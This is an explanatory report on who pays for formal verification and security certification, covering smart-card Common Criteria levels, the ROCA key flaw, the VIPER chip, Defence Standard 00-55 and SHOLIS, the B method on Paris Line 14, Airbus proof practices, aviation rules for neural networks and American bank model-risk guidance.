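EAL7 certificates go to very small products. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2026) lists them for products including two data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and a Thales virtual machine for Java Card. The virtual machine runs several applications on one card and has to keep them separate, for example a bank's from a transport operator's.

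In the late 2000s, Nguyen of the card maker Gemalto, which Thales later bought, announced that a commercial Java Card product had met all of EAL7's development requirements with the help of Coq, a program for checking proofs. According to CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products*, Thales also went to a French research institute for formal proof of a Java Card system. Both were commercial purchases of proof, which fits the expectation that technically able companies will pay for it when the product is small enough.

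### Who requires the certificates

The clearest legal requirement is for electronic signatures. European Union law gives a "qualified" electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one, but only if the signer uses a certified device. A 2016 Commission decision sets the Common Criteria and a group of European protection profiles as the standard for devices that themselves hold the signer's key. The profiles require EAL4 plus the hardest attack tests.

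The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, specifies what passport chips store and how border readers communicate with them. Its specifications let countries read each other's passports but leave security certification largely to the issuing states. The European Union's technical rules require Common Criteria certification against protection profiles published by BSI. European law also requires certification for the cards that lorry drivers put in their tachographs, the devices that record driving hours.

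Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks approve payment-card chips separately, through EMVCo, a company they own together. A bank-card chip therefore does not always need a Common Criteria certificate, though a maker who wants to sell the same chip for passports will get one. Many of the same laboratories test chips under both schemes, and a chip maker can reuse much of its Common Criteria evidence for EMVCo approval.

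None of these rules requires a formal model. Chip makers that certify chips at EAL6 exceed the rules, probably because one chip goes into many products and the maker wants to satisfy its most demanding customer. Competition may also play a part, since a government comparing tenders can easily see that a rival's chip has a higher level. Suppliers choose to pay for the model, but law and the card networks have already made the market large.

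### Why chips can carry the cost

If a chip maker spends $3 million on a formal model and the extra evaluation, and sells 100 million chips, the expense adds 3 cents to the cost of each chip. The same expense would have added more than $100,000 to the cost of each copy of Honeywell's SCOMP, which sold fewer than 30.

Chips also change slowly. In December 2025 the French agency issued a new certificate for a Thales card platform that it had first certified in 2017. When a product changes, the supplier often needs to evaluate only the new layer, because certificates build on one another. A passport application can rely on the certificate of the card's operating system, which relies on that of the chip. This lowers the cost of reverification, but a flaw in the chip affects every layer above it.

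Buyers have their own reasons to want the evidence before they buy. A thief can take a stolen card home and measure its power consumption while it computes, or open it and probe its circuits. If someone finds a working attack, the issuer may have to replace millions of cards. Banks also often have to refund customers for unauthorised payments.

Anderson suggests that a bank may want a certified card so that it can blame customers for fraud by arguing that the card could not have been at fault. Such a bank would value the certificate even if the evaluation was poor. What banks pay for certified cards is therefore weaker evidence of how much security they want. This applies less to a passport office, which has no customer to blame for a forged passport.

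Shared requirements also help. Jtsec found that in 2024, 80 products used the same security-chip protection profile, which chip makers had helped to write, and that these products accounted for 43 per cent of European certificates based on a profile. A maker can use one body of evidence with dozens of governments and card issuers, so no single buyer has to be large enough to pay for it alone.

### General-purpose software and the American retreat from levels

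The portal has 712 valid certificates for chips and smart cards, compared with 39 for operating systems and 13 for databases. Anderson notes that Common Criteria evaluations of Windows and Linux, like Windows NT's earlier C2 rating, typically covered only a workstation with no network connection or removable media. The evaluations did not cover monthly security patches. Hospitals once had to run an obsolete, unsafe configuration because it was the accredited one, and attackers used those computers in the first large distributed denial-of-service attack.

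Government could not easily demand more because, as Anderson puts it, a million government users cannot impose their will on 500 million users of Windows and Office. Certificates did not impress the wider market much either. After the attacks of September 2001, Oracle advertised its software as "Unbreakable" and claimed to have spent a million dollars on each of fourteen evaluations, but the campaign lost momentum when people broke the products.

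From about 2009 the American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, moved away from assurance levels. Officials thought that mid-level evaluations were too slow and expensive, and that laboratories spent their time on documents and reached results nobody could compare. The scheme now requires a protection profile for each type of technology, with specific tests that any laboratory should be able to repeat. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that, unlike European profiles, the American ones do not allow a choice of level.

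All 181 valid American certificates, and most of those from Canada and Japan, now have no EAL. International recognition of higher EALs has also narrowed. Under the current arrangement, other members need only treat a certificate above EAL2 as EAL2, unless it follows a profile that the members developed together. European governments kept a separate agreement that recognises chip certificates up to EAL7.

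The American reasons make sense for a router, whose buyer probably gains more from a fixed list of tests than from a long design document. But these profiles give a supplier no higher grade to aim for and never require a formal model. jtsec's figures suggest that the market is splitting. Certificates with a profile and no level made up 39 per cent of the total in 2024, compared with 32 per cent over the five years from 2020. The shares of EAL5 and EAL6 also rose, while those of EAL2 to EAL4 fell.

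### An operating system at EAL6+

In 2008 the American scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B, a small operating system from Green Hills Software, at EAL6+. It was a separation kernel, which divides one computer into compartments and controls all communication between them. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, modelled the kernel mathematically and used a theorem prover to show that activity in one compartment could affect another only through permitted channels. The certificate covered the kernel on one circuit board with a particular PowerPC processor.

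The product was already used in military aircraft such as the F-22 and the B-2. Green Hills set up a subsidiary to sell the technology to businesses and civil agencies too, with Windows or Linux running inside a compartment. Most of those businesses and agencies kept buying ordinary Windows and Linux.

In 2011 the National Security Agency withdrew the protection profile behind the certificate, saying that a conforming kernel did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system built on it. This was a reasonable point about what the proof covered, but the withdrawal left other suppliers unable to earn the same certificate. Green Hills kept selling the product line for aircraft, whose makers had to satisfy flight-safety regulators anyway. The EAL6+ certificate seems to have added little demand beyond that.

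A later French case is similar. ANSSI (2019) certified ProvenCore, a small secure operating system from Prove&Run, at EAL7, and the developer sponsored the evaluation itself. The company's current page, ProvenRun's *Security and certifications*, describes work towards EAL5+ for ProvenCore on its own hardware. The new evaluation covers more than the kernel, so the lower level does not mean the software is weaker. But it suggests that customers want a certificate for something they can use, and a complete product is harder to take to EAL7.

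### Lenient laboratories and narrow claims

Anderson traces the scheme's main weakness, that the supplier pays for evaluation, to its European predecessor. A supplier can look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. The main safeguard is that a laboratory that does careless work could lose its licence to do evaluations. Anderson wrote in 2001 that he saw no usable way for an outsider to have a laboratory removed, even with solid evidence of incompetence.

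He got a chance to test this in 2007, when he and his colleagues broke the security of PIN terminals, the keypads on which shoppers enter their card codes. Both Visa and a Common Criteria laboratory had evaluated the terminals as secure. Visa refused to withdraw its approval. The British government replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it, so it was not the government's problem. Suppliers could go on calling the terminals "CC evaluated" as long as they did not say "CC certified".

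Suppliers also have room to choose which security claims are evaluated. One early smart-card profile dealt largely with keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attackers used probes or power measurements and did not need the design. A German profile for health workers' cards covered those attacks thoroughly. Both were at EAL4+, so a buyer who looked only at the level could not see this difference.

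Signature cards had a similar gap. Even if the card protects its key perfectly, a virus on the PC where the signer reads the document can send the card a different one to sign. The profiles left the PC out because the problem was too hard.

Anderson admits that people call him in when things have gone wrong, so his cases are not a fair sample. The chip market also has more protection than he found with the PIN terminals, because BSI and ANSSI employ specialists who review the laboratories' work, and many buyers are governments that can ask these agencies for advice. His argument is strongest where the certificate helps the buyer show due diligence, because neither buyer nor seller then has much reason to want a strict laboratory.

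### The ROCA flaw

The ROCA vulnerability shows that a certified chip can fail even when nobody has sought a lenient evaluation. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University found that an Infineon software library had been producing weak RSA keys since 2012 or earlier. Laboratories had evaluated chips containing the library, some at EAL5+.

An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes their product, and security depends on nobody being able to work out the primes from it. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library built each prime p from a formula:

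p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

M was a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and the chip chose k and a at random. The formula could produce far fewer primes than it should have. The researchers could recognise a weak key from its public half alone. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a standard length, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and breaking a 1,024-bit key less than $100. Estonia had issued around 750,000 affected identity cards and had to suspend the certificates needed to use them online until cardholders updated those certificates.

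The Common Criteria does not cover the strength of cryptographic algorithms, which may help explain why several evaluations missed the flaw. A formal policy model would probably not have revealed it either. Such a model can show that one application on the card cannot read another's secret key, but the flaw let attackers calculate the key without reading anything on the card.

Infineon kept its market. jtsec ranks it second among manufacturers by number of products certified between 2020 and 2024. Buyers still needed certified chips, and only a few companies make them.

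### What Europe has changed

The European Union has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which still uses the Common Criteria. It began in February 2025, and the first certificates on the portal, for an STMicroelectronics chip and a Thales tachograph card, date from March 2025. By mid-2026, sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listed EUCC certificates for passport and signature applications.

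The EUCC deals with some of Anderson's complaints. A supplier must watch for new vulnerabilities and handle them for as long as its certificate is valid, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the supplier doesn't. Certification bodies that issue the highest grade also review one another's work. The supplier still pays the laboratory, so the original incentive remains, but the laboratory is now more likely to face consequences for its mistakes.

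The new scheme does little to encourage formal proof. Its two grades, "substantial" and "high", depend on how hard the laboratory attacked the product. BSI (2026) certified L4Re, another separation kernel, as "high" at EAL4+, which does not require a formal model. Suppliers can still go on to EAL6 or EAL7, but a buyer who asks only for "high" gives them no reason to.

A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, lets the European Commission make certification compulsory for smart cards and similar chips. The lowest grade it can require is "substantial", well below what most card chips already have.

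## British defence and the Paris metro as buyers that required proof

In the 1990s two public buyers asked for mathematical evidence about the program as well as its design, which neither the Orange Book nor the Common Criteria required. The British Ministry of Defence wanted it for the most safety-critical software in its equipment, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wanted it for the software that keeps driverless trains apart. The Ministry dropped its requirement after about thirteen years. The Paris software became the first in a product line that its supplier has sold to other cities.

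### VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proven

In the 1980s the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory at Malvern, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), designed a microprocessor called VIPER for equipment whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft and reactor controls. In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected critical defence equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Charter Technologies, a company in Worcester, was licensed to sell the technology. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, calls the chip the first commercially available microprocessor whose design someone claimed to have proved correct.

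The designers described VIPER at several levels of detail. The top description stated what each instruction should do, and the bottom one listed the logic gates. A complete verification would have proved that each description agreed with the one above it, but only part of this was proved.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From the instructions to the smaller steps that carry them out | Machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University |
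| From those steps to the main blocks of the chip | Partial proof by Cohn |
| From the blocks to the logic gates | RSRE's own checking method, which relied heavily on human care until an automatic tool replaced it in 1989 |
| From the gates to the finished chip | Manufacturing controls and tests |

Cohn published the first of these results as *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1988). The proof relates two specifications of the chip, which is much less than a buyer would have expected from the title alone. Cohn warned in May 1988 that people might take RSRE's and Charter's claims to mean that the design could not fail, and that this misreading "could have catastrophic results". In a review for NASA, *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (1990), Brock and Hunt found that nobody had completed the formal verification.

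By then VIPER had a commercial user, the Australian company Teknis, which was building a A$12 million system for railway signals and crossings around the chip. Teknis had been working with VIPER for 18 months when it learned of the criticism, and it threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's report until a year after she delivered it to RSRE. Marconi, which made the circuits, had no commercial orders and was still waiting for the Ministry to say what it could guarantee.

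Charter then sued the Ministry. In May 1991 a minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control used it (Hansard, 1991). He would not say more because of the legal proceedings. By June Charter was in liquidation (Hansard). The case never came to trial, so no court ruled on what a supplier promises when it calls a product proven.

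The minister may have been right that VIPER was the best microprocessor available for such work, since RSRE had specified and tested it unusually carefully. But Charter's customers were paying for a claim about evidence, and the evidence had gaps even if the chip had no faults. A buyer in Teknis's position should ask which two descriptions a proof connects, and how the supplier got from the lower one to the product on sale. For VIPER, the answer would have been that the machine-checked proof stopped well above the level of the gates. The buyer should also ask for any outside review of the proof and have someone independent of the seller read it.

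### What Defence Standard 00-55 required

The Ministry published the interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, on buying safety-critical software, on 5 April 1991, seven weeks before the minister's answer about VIPER. A companion standard, 00-56, set out how suppliers should analyse hazards and divided software into four safety integrity levels. Software at the highest level, SIL4, could cause a catastrophe if it failed.

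Defence Standard 00-55 required formal methods for safety-critical software. The early drafts had called for the supplier to write a formal specification and a formal design, then argue formally that the design met the specification and the code met the design.

Suppliers objected, with some reason, that this level of formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time. According to a 1997 paper by Knight and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, industry made little use of formal methods because they added to development costs, required developers to understand difficult mathematics, and lacked adequate tools.

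The full standard followed in 1997. It still required formal specification and design for the most critical software, along with testing and automatic analysis of the code. It also called for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software was safe enough for its purpose.

### Proof and testing on SHOLIS

The best evidence on whether suppliers could meet the 1991 requirement comes from SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings, such as wind, with stored limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. The British company Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software. King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), believe it was the first project completed under the interim standard. The project began in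 1993, so the Ministry waited years for a finished example.

Praxis first wrote a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a mathematical notation for describing what a system stores and what each operation does to it. Two engineers then wrote roughly 150 proofs about the Z text, mostly by hand. Many of these checked that an operation covered every situation in which someone could use it. For example, if an operation raises a setting by one and the setting has a maximum, the proof fails unless the specification states what happens at the maximum.

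They also proved the main safety properties. SHOLIS had to give a warning when readings were outside the limits and stay silent when they were inside, because a false alarm could prevent an aircraft from landing safely.

Praxis wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. SPARK omits features that make programs hard to reason about, and lets programmers state what must be true before and after each procedure runs. A tool turns these statements into verification conditions, logical formulas that must hold if the code does what its author stated. The tool generated about 9,000 conditions for SHOLIS, and software proved 6,800 automatically.

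Most of the 9,000 proofs were about crashes. Suppose a program computes an average as (A + B)/2 on a machine whose largest number is 32,767. If A and B are both 30,000, their sum is too large for the machine, even though the average is not, and the program crashes. The engineers proved that no such error could occur anywhere in SHOLIS, including the less critical parts, because a crash there could also stop the alarms.

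The project found 330 faults and took 19 person-years. The percentages below come from an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999), which defined a fault slightly more broadly. The last column is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Checking phase | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
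| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Proof of the specification found as many faults as unit testing, in which programmers test each small piece of code separately, with a tenth of the effort. The two kinds of proof together took about 1.2 person-years, compared with almost five for unit testing.

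The comparison somewhat favours the Z proofs, since they came first and could catch mistakes that a later phase would have found. But reviewers had already gone through the specification before the proofs began. While two engineers worked on the proofs, a separate team put similar effort into studying the same text to write test cases. The two engineers found 50 faults in the specification, and the other team found four. King and colleagues think the engineers did better because they had to understand the text more deeply. In six cases the proof raised no problem, but the engineer working on it noticed that the specification required the wrong thing.

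The code proofs were at a disadvantage because much of the unit testing came before them. They still exposed a path through the program that violated a safety-related condition, and a developer could then reproduce the fault by pressing a few buttons. Testing found rounding errors in two critical calculations that the proof tools could not reason about.

The study covered one commercial project, and three of its four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools. The four had not analysed how serious the faults were, and they had no evidence yet on what reverification would cost when SHOLIS changed.

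The proof also had gaps. One procedure in the middle of the program needed a 315-line statement of what it should achieve. A full statement for the scheduler above it would have been at least ten times longer, so the engineers proved only selected properties of the scheduler. The software that drove the displays and other devices had no formal specification, so the engineers had to write down their assumptions about it. The compiler was also unverified, and they switched off part of it after finding a bug.

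SHOLIS answers the objection that nobody could meet 00-55's requirements, at least for a fairly simple program on a single processor. King and colleagues doubted that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

### From required methods to safety goals

In 2004 a new issue of 00-56 replaced 00-55 and set goals instead of prescribing techniques. The contractor had to show in a safety case that the risks were acceptably low, but could choose what evidence to use. When the Ministry later reused the number 00-55 for a standard on programmable equipment, it again let contractors build on recognised civil standards.

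The main argument for setting goals rather than prescribing methods is about responsibility. A supplier that follows a prescribed method can say it did what the contract required, even if the product is dangerous. A prescription can also stay in force after the technology it was written for has been replaced, and it makes existing equipment hard to buy. An aircraft computer developed for a civil or American customer might have worked well for years but have no formal specification, and writing one afterwards would be slow and expensive.

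A contractor can still use proof to meet the goals, but can win the work without it. The change therefore removed the demand that requiring proof had created, unless a contractor expected proof to save money or the officials judging the safety case rejected weaker evidence.

### How the B method gets from a rule to a program

In the 1980s, RATP commissioned SACEM, a computer system that controls train speeds on the busy RER A line. After the suppliers had written the software, engineers wrote a new, formal specification and tried to prove that the code met it. They found about twenty errors in the design and code, and the system entered service a year late. This experience led RATP to want formal methods from the start on its next big project, the driverless Line 14. The supplier, Matra Transport, later part of Siemens, used the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial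 had developed.

B takes the engineer from a mathematical rule to a program in small steps, with a proof at each one. Suppose a line is divided into numbered sections and each train holds exactly one. Write pos(t) for the section that train t holds. The engineer starts with an abstract specification, which contains a safety rule:

pos(t) ≠ pos(u) for any two different trains t and u.

It also describes an operation, move(t, s), by which train t requests section s. If no train holds s, pos(t) becomes s. Otherwise nothing changes.

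The B software then produces a proof obligation, a statement that must be true for the operation to be safe. In this case, the statement is that if the rule holds before the move, it also holds afterward. This is easy to prove because no train held s before the move and no other train has moved. An automatic prover proves most obligations, and engineers guide it through the rest.

The engineer then refines the specification by replacing part of it with something closer to a program. Searching through every train before each move would be slow, so she adds a table, busy, and links it to the specification by stating that busy(s) is true exactly when some train holds section s. The refined operation looks up busy(s) and, if it is false, sets busy(pos(t)) to false, busy(s) to true and pos(t) to s.

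This step has its own proof obligations, which require the engineer to show that the table stays accurate and that the refined operation does only what the abstract one allows. She needs the safety rule again because the program may mark the old section as free only if no other train is in it. If she had forgotten to set busy(s) to true, the proof would fail. A test might miss this mistake unless it sent a second train to the same section.

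Refinement continues until the text contains only simple instructions that a translator can turn into Ada. The proofs then link the safety rule to the text the translator reads, without a gap like the one in VIPER. They don't cover the translator, the compiler or the computer, where errors could still occur. Line 14's computers reduce that risk by attaching a check code to each value as they calculate. A compiler error or a hardware fault should produce an invalid code, and the system then stops the trains.

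B covers only code that runs in sequence without interruption, not timing or the basic software underneath. People must also check that the abstract specification matches what the railway needs, which takes a lot of reading. In one later train-protection program, the B specifications run to about 50,000 lines and the final implementations to 45,000. To avoid copying the program into the specification, engineers specify only which results are acceptable and leave the choice among them to the program. For example, the specification might allow any free platform, while the program picks the lowest-numbered one.

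### Line 14 and the lines that followed

Line 14 opened in October 1998. *Météor* (Behm et al., 1999) reports about 115,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. The B code produced about 27,800 proof obligations. The automatic prover handled about 92 per cent of them, and engineers needed roughly seven person-months to prove the rest. Tests after the proofs found no faults in the proved software. The line was still running the first version of the software in 2007.

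Like the SHOLIS study, this account comes from people who worked on the project. But the absence of faults is easier to trust than it would be for a product with few users, because Line 14 has carried hundreds of thousands of passengers a day on trains with no driver to step in.

Matra and then Siemens also used a process with no unit tests. The company created it for Line 14, and *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, a presentation on the shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, describes it. SHOLIS had both proofs and unit tests, and the unit tests took a quarter of all effort. King and colleagues examined a sample of the faults those tests found and concluded that code proof would also have caught them, except for the rounding errors. The supplier in Paris could therefore offset the effort of proof by skipping unit tests. Regulators in other industries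 have had to decide whether to allow this exchange, known as certification credit.

The engineering company ClearSy developed the airport shuttle's program for Siemens. It had about 150,000 lines, and *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* calls it the largest B application up to then. The same paper says that Siemens and Alstom, the two main suppliers of B-based train control, reused as many existing models as they could for each new metro. Siemens also used B to equip New York's Canarsie Line, which links Brooklyn and Manhattan (Essamé and Dollé, 2006, *B in Large-Scale Projects*).

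Reusing the program is practical because much of the difference between two lines is data. The program can take the track layout, gradients and signal positions as inputs, and developers can prove that it keeps trains apart on any layout that meets certain conditions. For a new city, they then check that its data meet those conditions, which takes much less work than a new set of proofs. Siemens used a tool based on B for this kind of check on Paris Line 1, which RATP converted to driverless running in 2011 and 2012. RATP finished converting Line 4 in early 2024, again with Siemens equipment.

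### Why the Paris requirement lasted

A narrow safety property made proof possible in both countries, so it cannot explain why only one went on using proof. RATP needed a guarantee that trains would not collide, which is much easier to specify than "the computer must be secure". SHOLIS had to warn outside the limits and give no warning inside them, and Praxis proved that property. The need for a narrow property may help explain why the British requirement was hard to sustain across all defence equipment, since 00-55 applied to many kinds of system, each of which needed its own specification.

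Slow change doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Metro software and warship equipment can both run for a decade with few changes. SHOLIS kept its helicopter limits in a database so that data for a new helicopter could be added without changing the program. Both buyers could have used one proof for many years.

The buyers' own engineers are a better explanation. RATP had a team that examined the safety software it bought, and after SACEM its staff knew what formal methods could find and how much it cost to find errors late. On SHOLIS, a separate team inside Praxis reviewed a sample of the Z proofs and found only typing errors. The customer reviewed none of the proofs, so the Ministry was requiring evidence it did not read and had little basis for deciding whether it was worth the price.

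The Ministry had able technical experts at RSRE, who had designed VIPER. But they were developing and promoting a product, not helping procurement officers check what suppliers delivered. A technically able organisation can still be a weak buyer if its experts aren't involved in purchasing.

Sales to other cities probably mattered even more. Siemens could reuse its B models at the airport and in New York, so each contract helped pay for work that RATP had first required. SHOLIS was for British naval vessels, and few other customers wanted the same program. Praxis could reuse its tools and skills, and it did find other work for them. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, cites iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, as evidence of how far the use of formal techniques had come since SHOLIS. But skills make a supplier's next proof cheaper to start, whereas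 Siemens began its next contract with much of the proof already done.

With only two buyers, it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed. It is also unclear how much of the later Paris demand came from RATP's requirement, because Siemens might have stayed with B even without it. Siemens had trained its engineers, built its tools and dropped unit tests, so going back to ordinary development would have been expensive.

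Like the Ministry, RATP now lets suppliers choose how to write their software. Some suppliers do not use B, so RATP's engineers developed PERF, a process that translates a supplier's finished code into a formal model and tries to prove safety properties of that model. With PERF, RATP's own staff can still do the proof.

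## Aircraft makers, banks and the evidence their regulators accept

RATP's engineers could judge the evidence about its trains themselves. Aircraft makers and banks also have to satisfy a regulator, and the evidence it accepts affects which kind of assurance they pay for. Aviation authorities let a formal proof replace some tests, so Airbus has had a financial reason to use proof. American bank supervisors expect banks to examine their models critically, but they don't let a proof replace other checks in this way. Banks mostly ask AI vendors for information, audit rights and acceptance of liability.

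### How a proof can replace a test

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which an international committee published in 2011. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it as the accepted route to approval with both the American regulator, the FAA, and its European counterpart, EASA. The standard sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause. A failure at level A could lead to the loss of the aircraft, while one at level D has only minor effects, such as a little extra work for the crew.

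Much of the expense at the higher levels comes from testing. Engineers test the program against its detailed requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a program raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. The engineers need three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests.

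DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets applicants use proof instead of some of these tests. The proof method must be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when the property might fail, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Because there may be no unit tests to measure coverage with, the applicant must show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about a program can't reveal hardware faults such as a badly wired circuit board.

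Certification credit of this kind can transform a supplier's costs. Take again the hypothetical supplier with a $20 million first proof and four reverifications at $3 million each, which needed more than 320 buyers paying an extra $100,000. Now suppose the proof replaces tests that would have cost $15 million for the first release and $4 million for each later one. The added cost becomes

(20 − 15) + 4 × (3 − 4) = $1 million,

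and eleven buyers are enough. If the tests had cost slightly more, the supplier would choose the proof even if no customer paid extra for it.

### Unit proofs at Airbus

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that Airbus had been bringing formal verification into its avionics work since 2001, before the DO-333 supplement existed. The previous standard, DO-178B, treated formal methods as an alternative that each applicant had to justify to the authorities. DO-333 therefore made an existing practice easier to get approved, but it did not create Airbus's interest.

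A unit proof covers every permitted input to a small function, while a unit test tries only chosen ones. The engineer writes the function's requirements as logical conditions and uses a tool to try to prove that the code meets them. Airbus used Caveat, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, for some of the C code on the A380.

Suppose a function adds a pilot's command x to a trim setting t, and the result must stay between −20 and 20 degrees. The programmer writes:

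r = x + t; if r > 20, then r = 20.

Two tests, one with x = 5 and t = 0 and one with x = 19 and t = 5, together run every statement and both outcomes of the decision. Both give correct results. The proof tool works backward from the requirement. If x + t is above 20, the function returns 20, which is allowed. Otherwise it returns x + t, so the requirement holds only if x + t is at least −20. Nothing in the code guarantees this, so the proof fails. With x = −19 and t = −5, for example, the function would return −24. The proof attempt exposes this error even if nobody thinks to test a low value, though a careful tester probably would have.

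The approach also makes reverification easier. Each proof relies on the written conditions of the functions it calls, not on their code, so if a programmer rewrites one function without changing its conditions, the engineer has to redo only that function's proof.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes formal verification at Airbus and Dassault Aviation as a cost-effective alternative to testing. Employees of both manufacturers and of AdaCore, which sells proof tools, helped write it, so it is not an independent audit. But its conclusion fits the more precise measurements from SHOLIS, where code proof took far less effort than unit testing.

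Airbus's later behaviour is better evidence that replacing unit tests with proofs saved money. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a newer Airbus process built around proof. Regulators never required proof, so Airbus could have gone back to testing at any time if unit proofs had been more expensive than the tests they replaced.

Some of the proofs need very little labour. Astrée, a tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris, looks for errors such as division by zero and numbers too large for the machine to represent. Its developers report that in 2003 it automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, which had 132,000 lines of C, contained no such errors. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. Nobody has to write a specification for each function to check a property this general, and reverifying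 a new version mostly means running the tool again.

### A proven compiler for flight controls

Unit proofs are about the source code, but the aircraft runs machine code. An applicant who wants credit for a source-code proof must show that the result also holds for the machine code, since a compiler bug could make it false there.

Airbus traditionally turned off the compiler's optimisations for flight-control software so that the machine code followed the source closely enough for engineers to compare the two. The unoptimised code was slow, which matters because a flight-control program must finish its calculations within a fixed time, many times a second.

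CompCert, a French compiler with machine-checked proofs of its core algorithms, offered another way. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, including CompCert's creator, Xavier Leroy, tested it on Airbus code in *Towards Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in Flight Control Software* (2011). On average, it cut the worst-case running time by about 12 per cent compared with an ordinary compiler with its optimisations off. With every optimisation on, the ordinary compiler cut the time further, but its output was much harder to match to the source code.

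The proof is worth money to Airbus because it permits compiler optimisations that the certification process otherwise discourages. A company making phone apps can turn on its compiler's optimisations without such a proof, so it would gain little from CompCert.

The German company AbsInt has sold commercial licences for CompCert since 2015. The engine maker MTU used it for software controlling emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations. The same proven compiler can serve aircraft, power stations and other uses, so its supplier can spread the cost of the proofs over customers in different industries.

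### Neural networks at the lower levels

Structural coverage means little for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nearly every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Engineers also cannot trace individual weights back to written requirements. Regulators have so far dealt with the problem mainly by keeping networks away from the most critical functions, rather than by replacing these checks with proof.

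Under its guidance, EASA will at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in level A or B components. It asks applicants to document their data, show that the network copes with small disturbances, and give measurable bounds on how well it will perform on new inputs. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 report by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, studied formal analysis of neural networks as a way to meet such objectives. EASA was still exploring the idea in 2025, and in November that year it published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment.

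The FAA works through individual projects. Collins proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore bad advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its intended conditions and its training data, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder.

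The American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard. According to their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that do not learn in service and goes no higher than level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting material and for a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

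None of this amounts to the general credit that DO-333 gives for proofs about ordinary software. An applicant can offer a proof about a network as supporting evidence, but can't count on dropping a known set of tests in return. Proofs save the most work at levels A and B, where testing is most demanding, but regulators and the draft standard exclude networks from those levels. At level D, DO-178C requires so little detailed testing that a proof has little to replace.

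The FAA may give proof a larger role than the draft standard does. It objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a network and covers the finished product too little. The evidence it wants includes the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Verification tools can prove a bound on sensitivity for a small network. The FAA also wants figures for expected error and statistical confidence, but these depend on the data, so a proof about the network can't provide them.

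### What American supervisors asked of bank models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number.

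Under the guidance, people independent of those who built or used a model were to validate it by checking whether its theory made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve called the guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them corrected. This depended on incentives, competence and influence, so a junior analyst who found an error but could not stop a profitable product would not provide effective challenge.

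Banks also had to do this work for models they bought. SR 11-7 called for the vendor to explain the model's design and provide test results, and for the bank to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the output changed, or compare the results with another model's.

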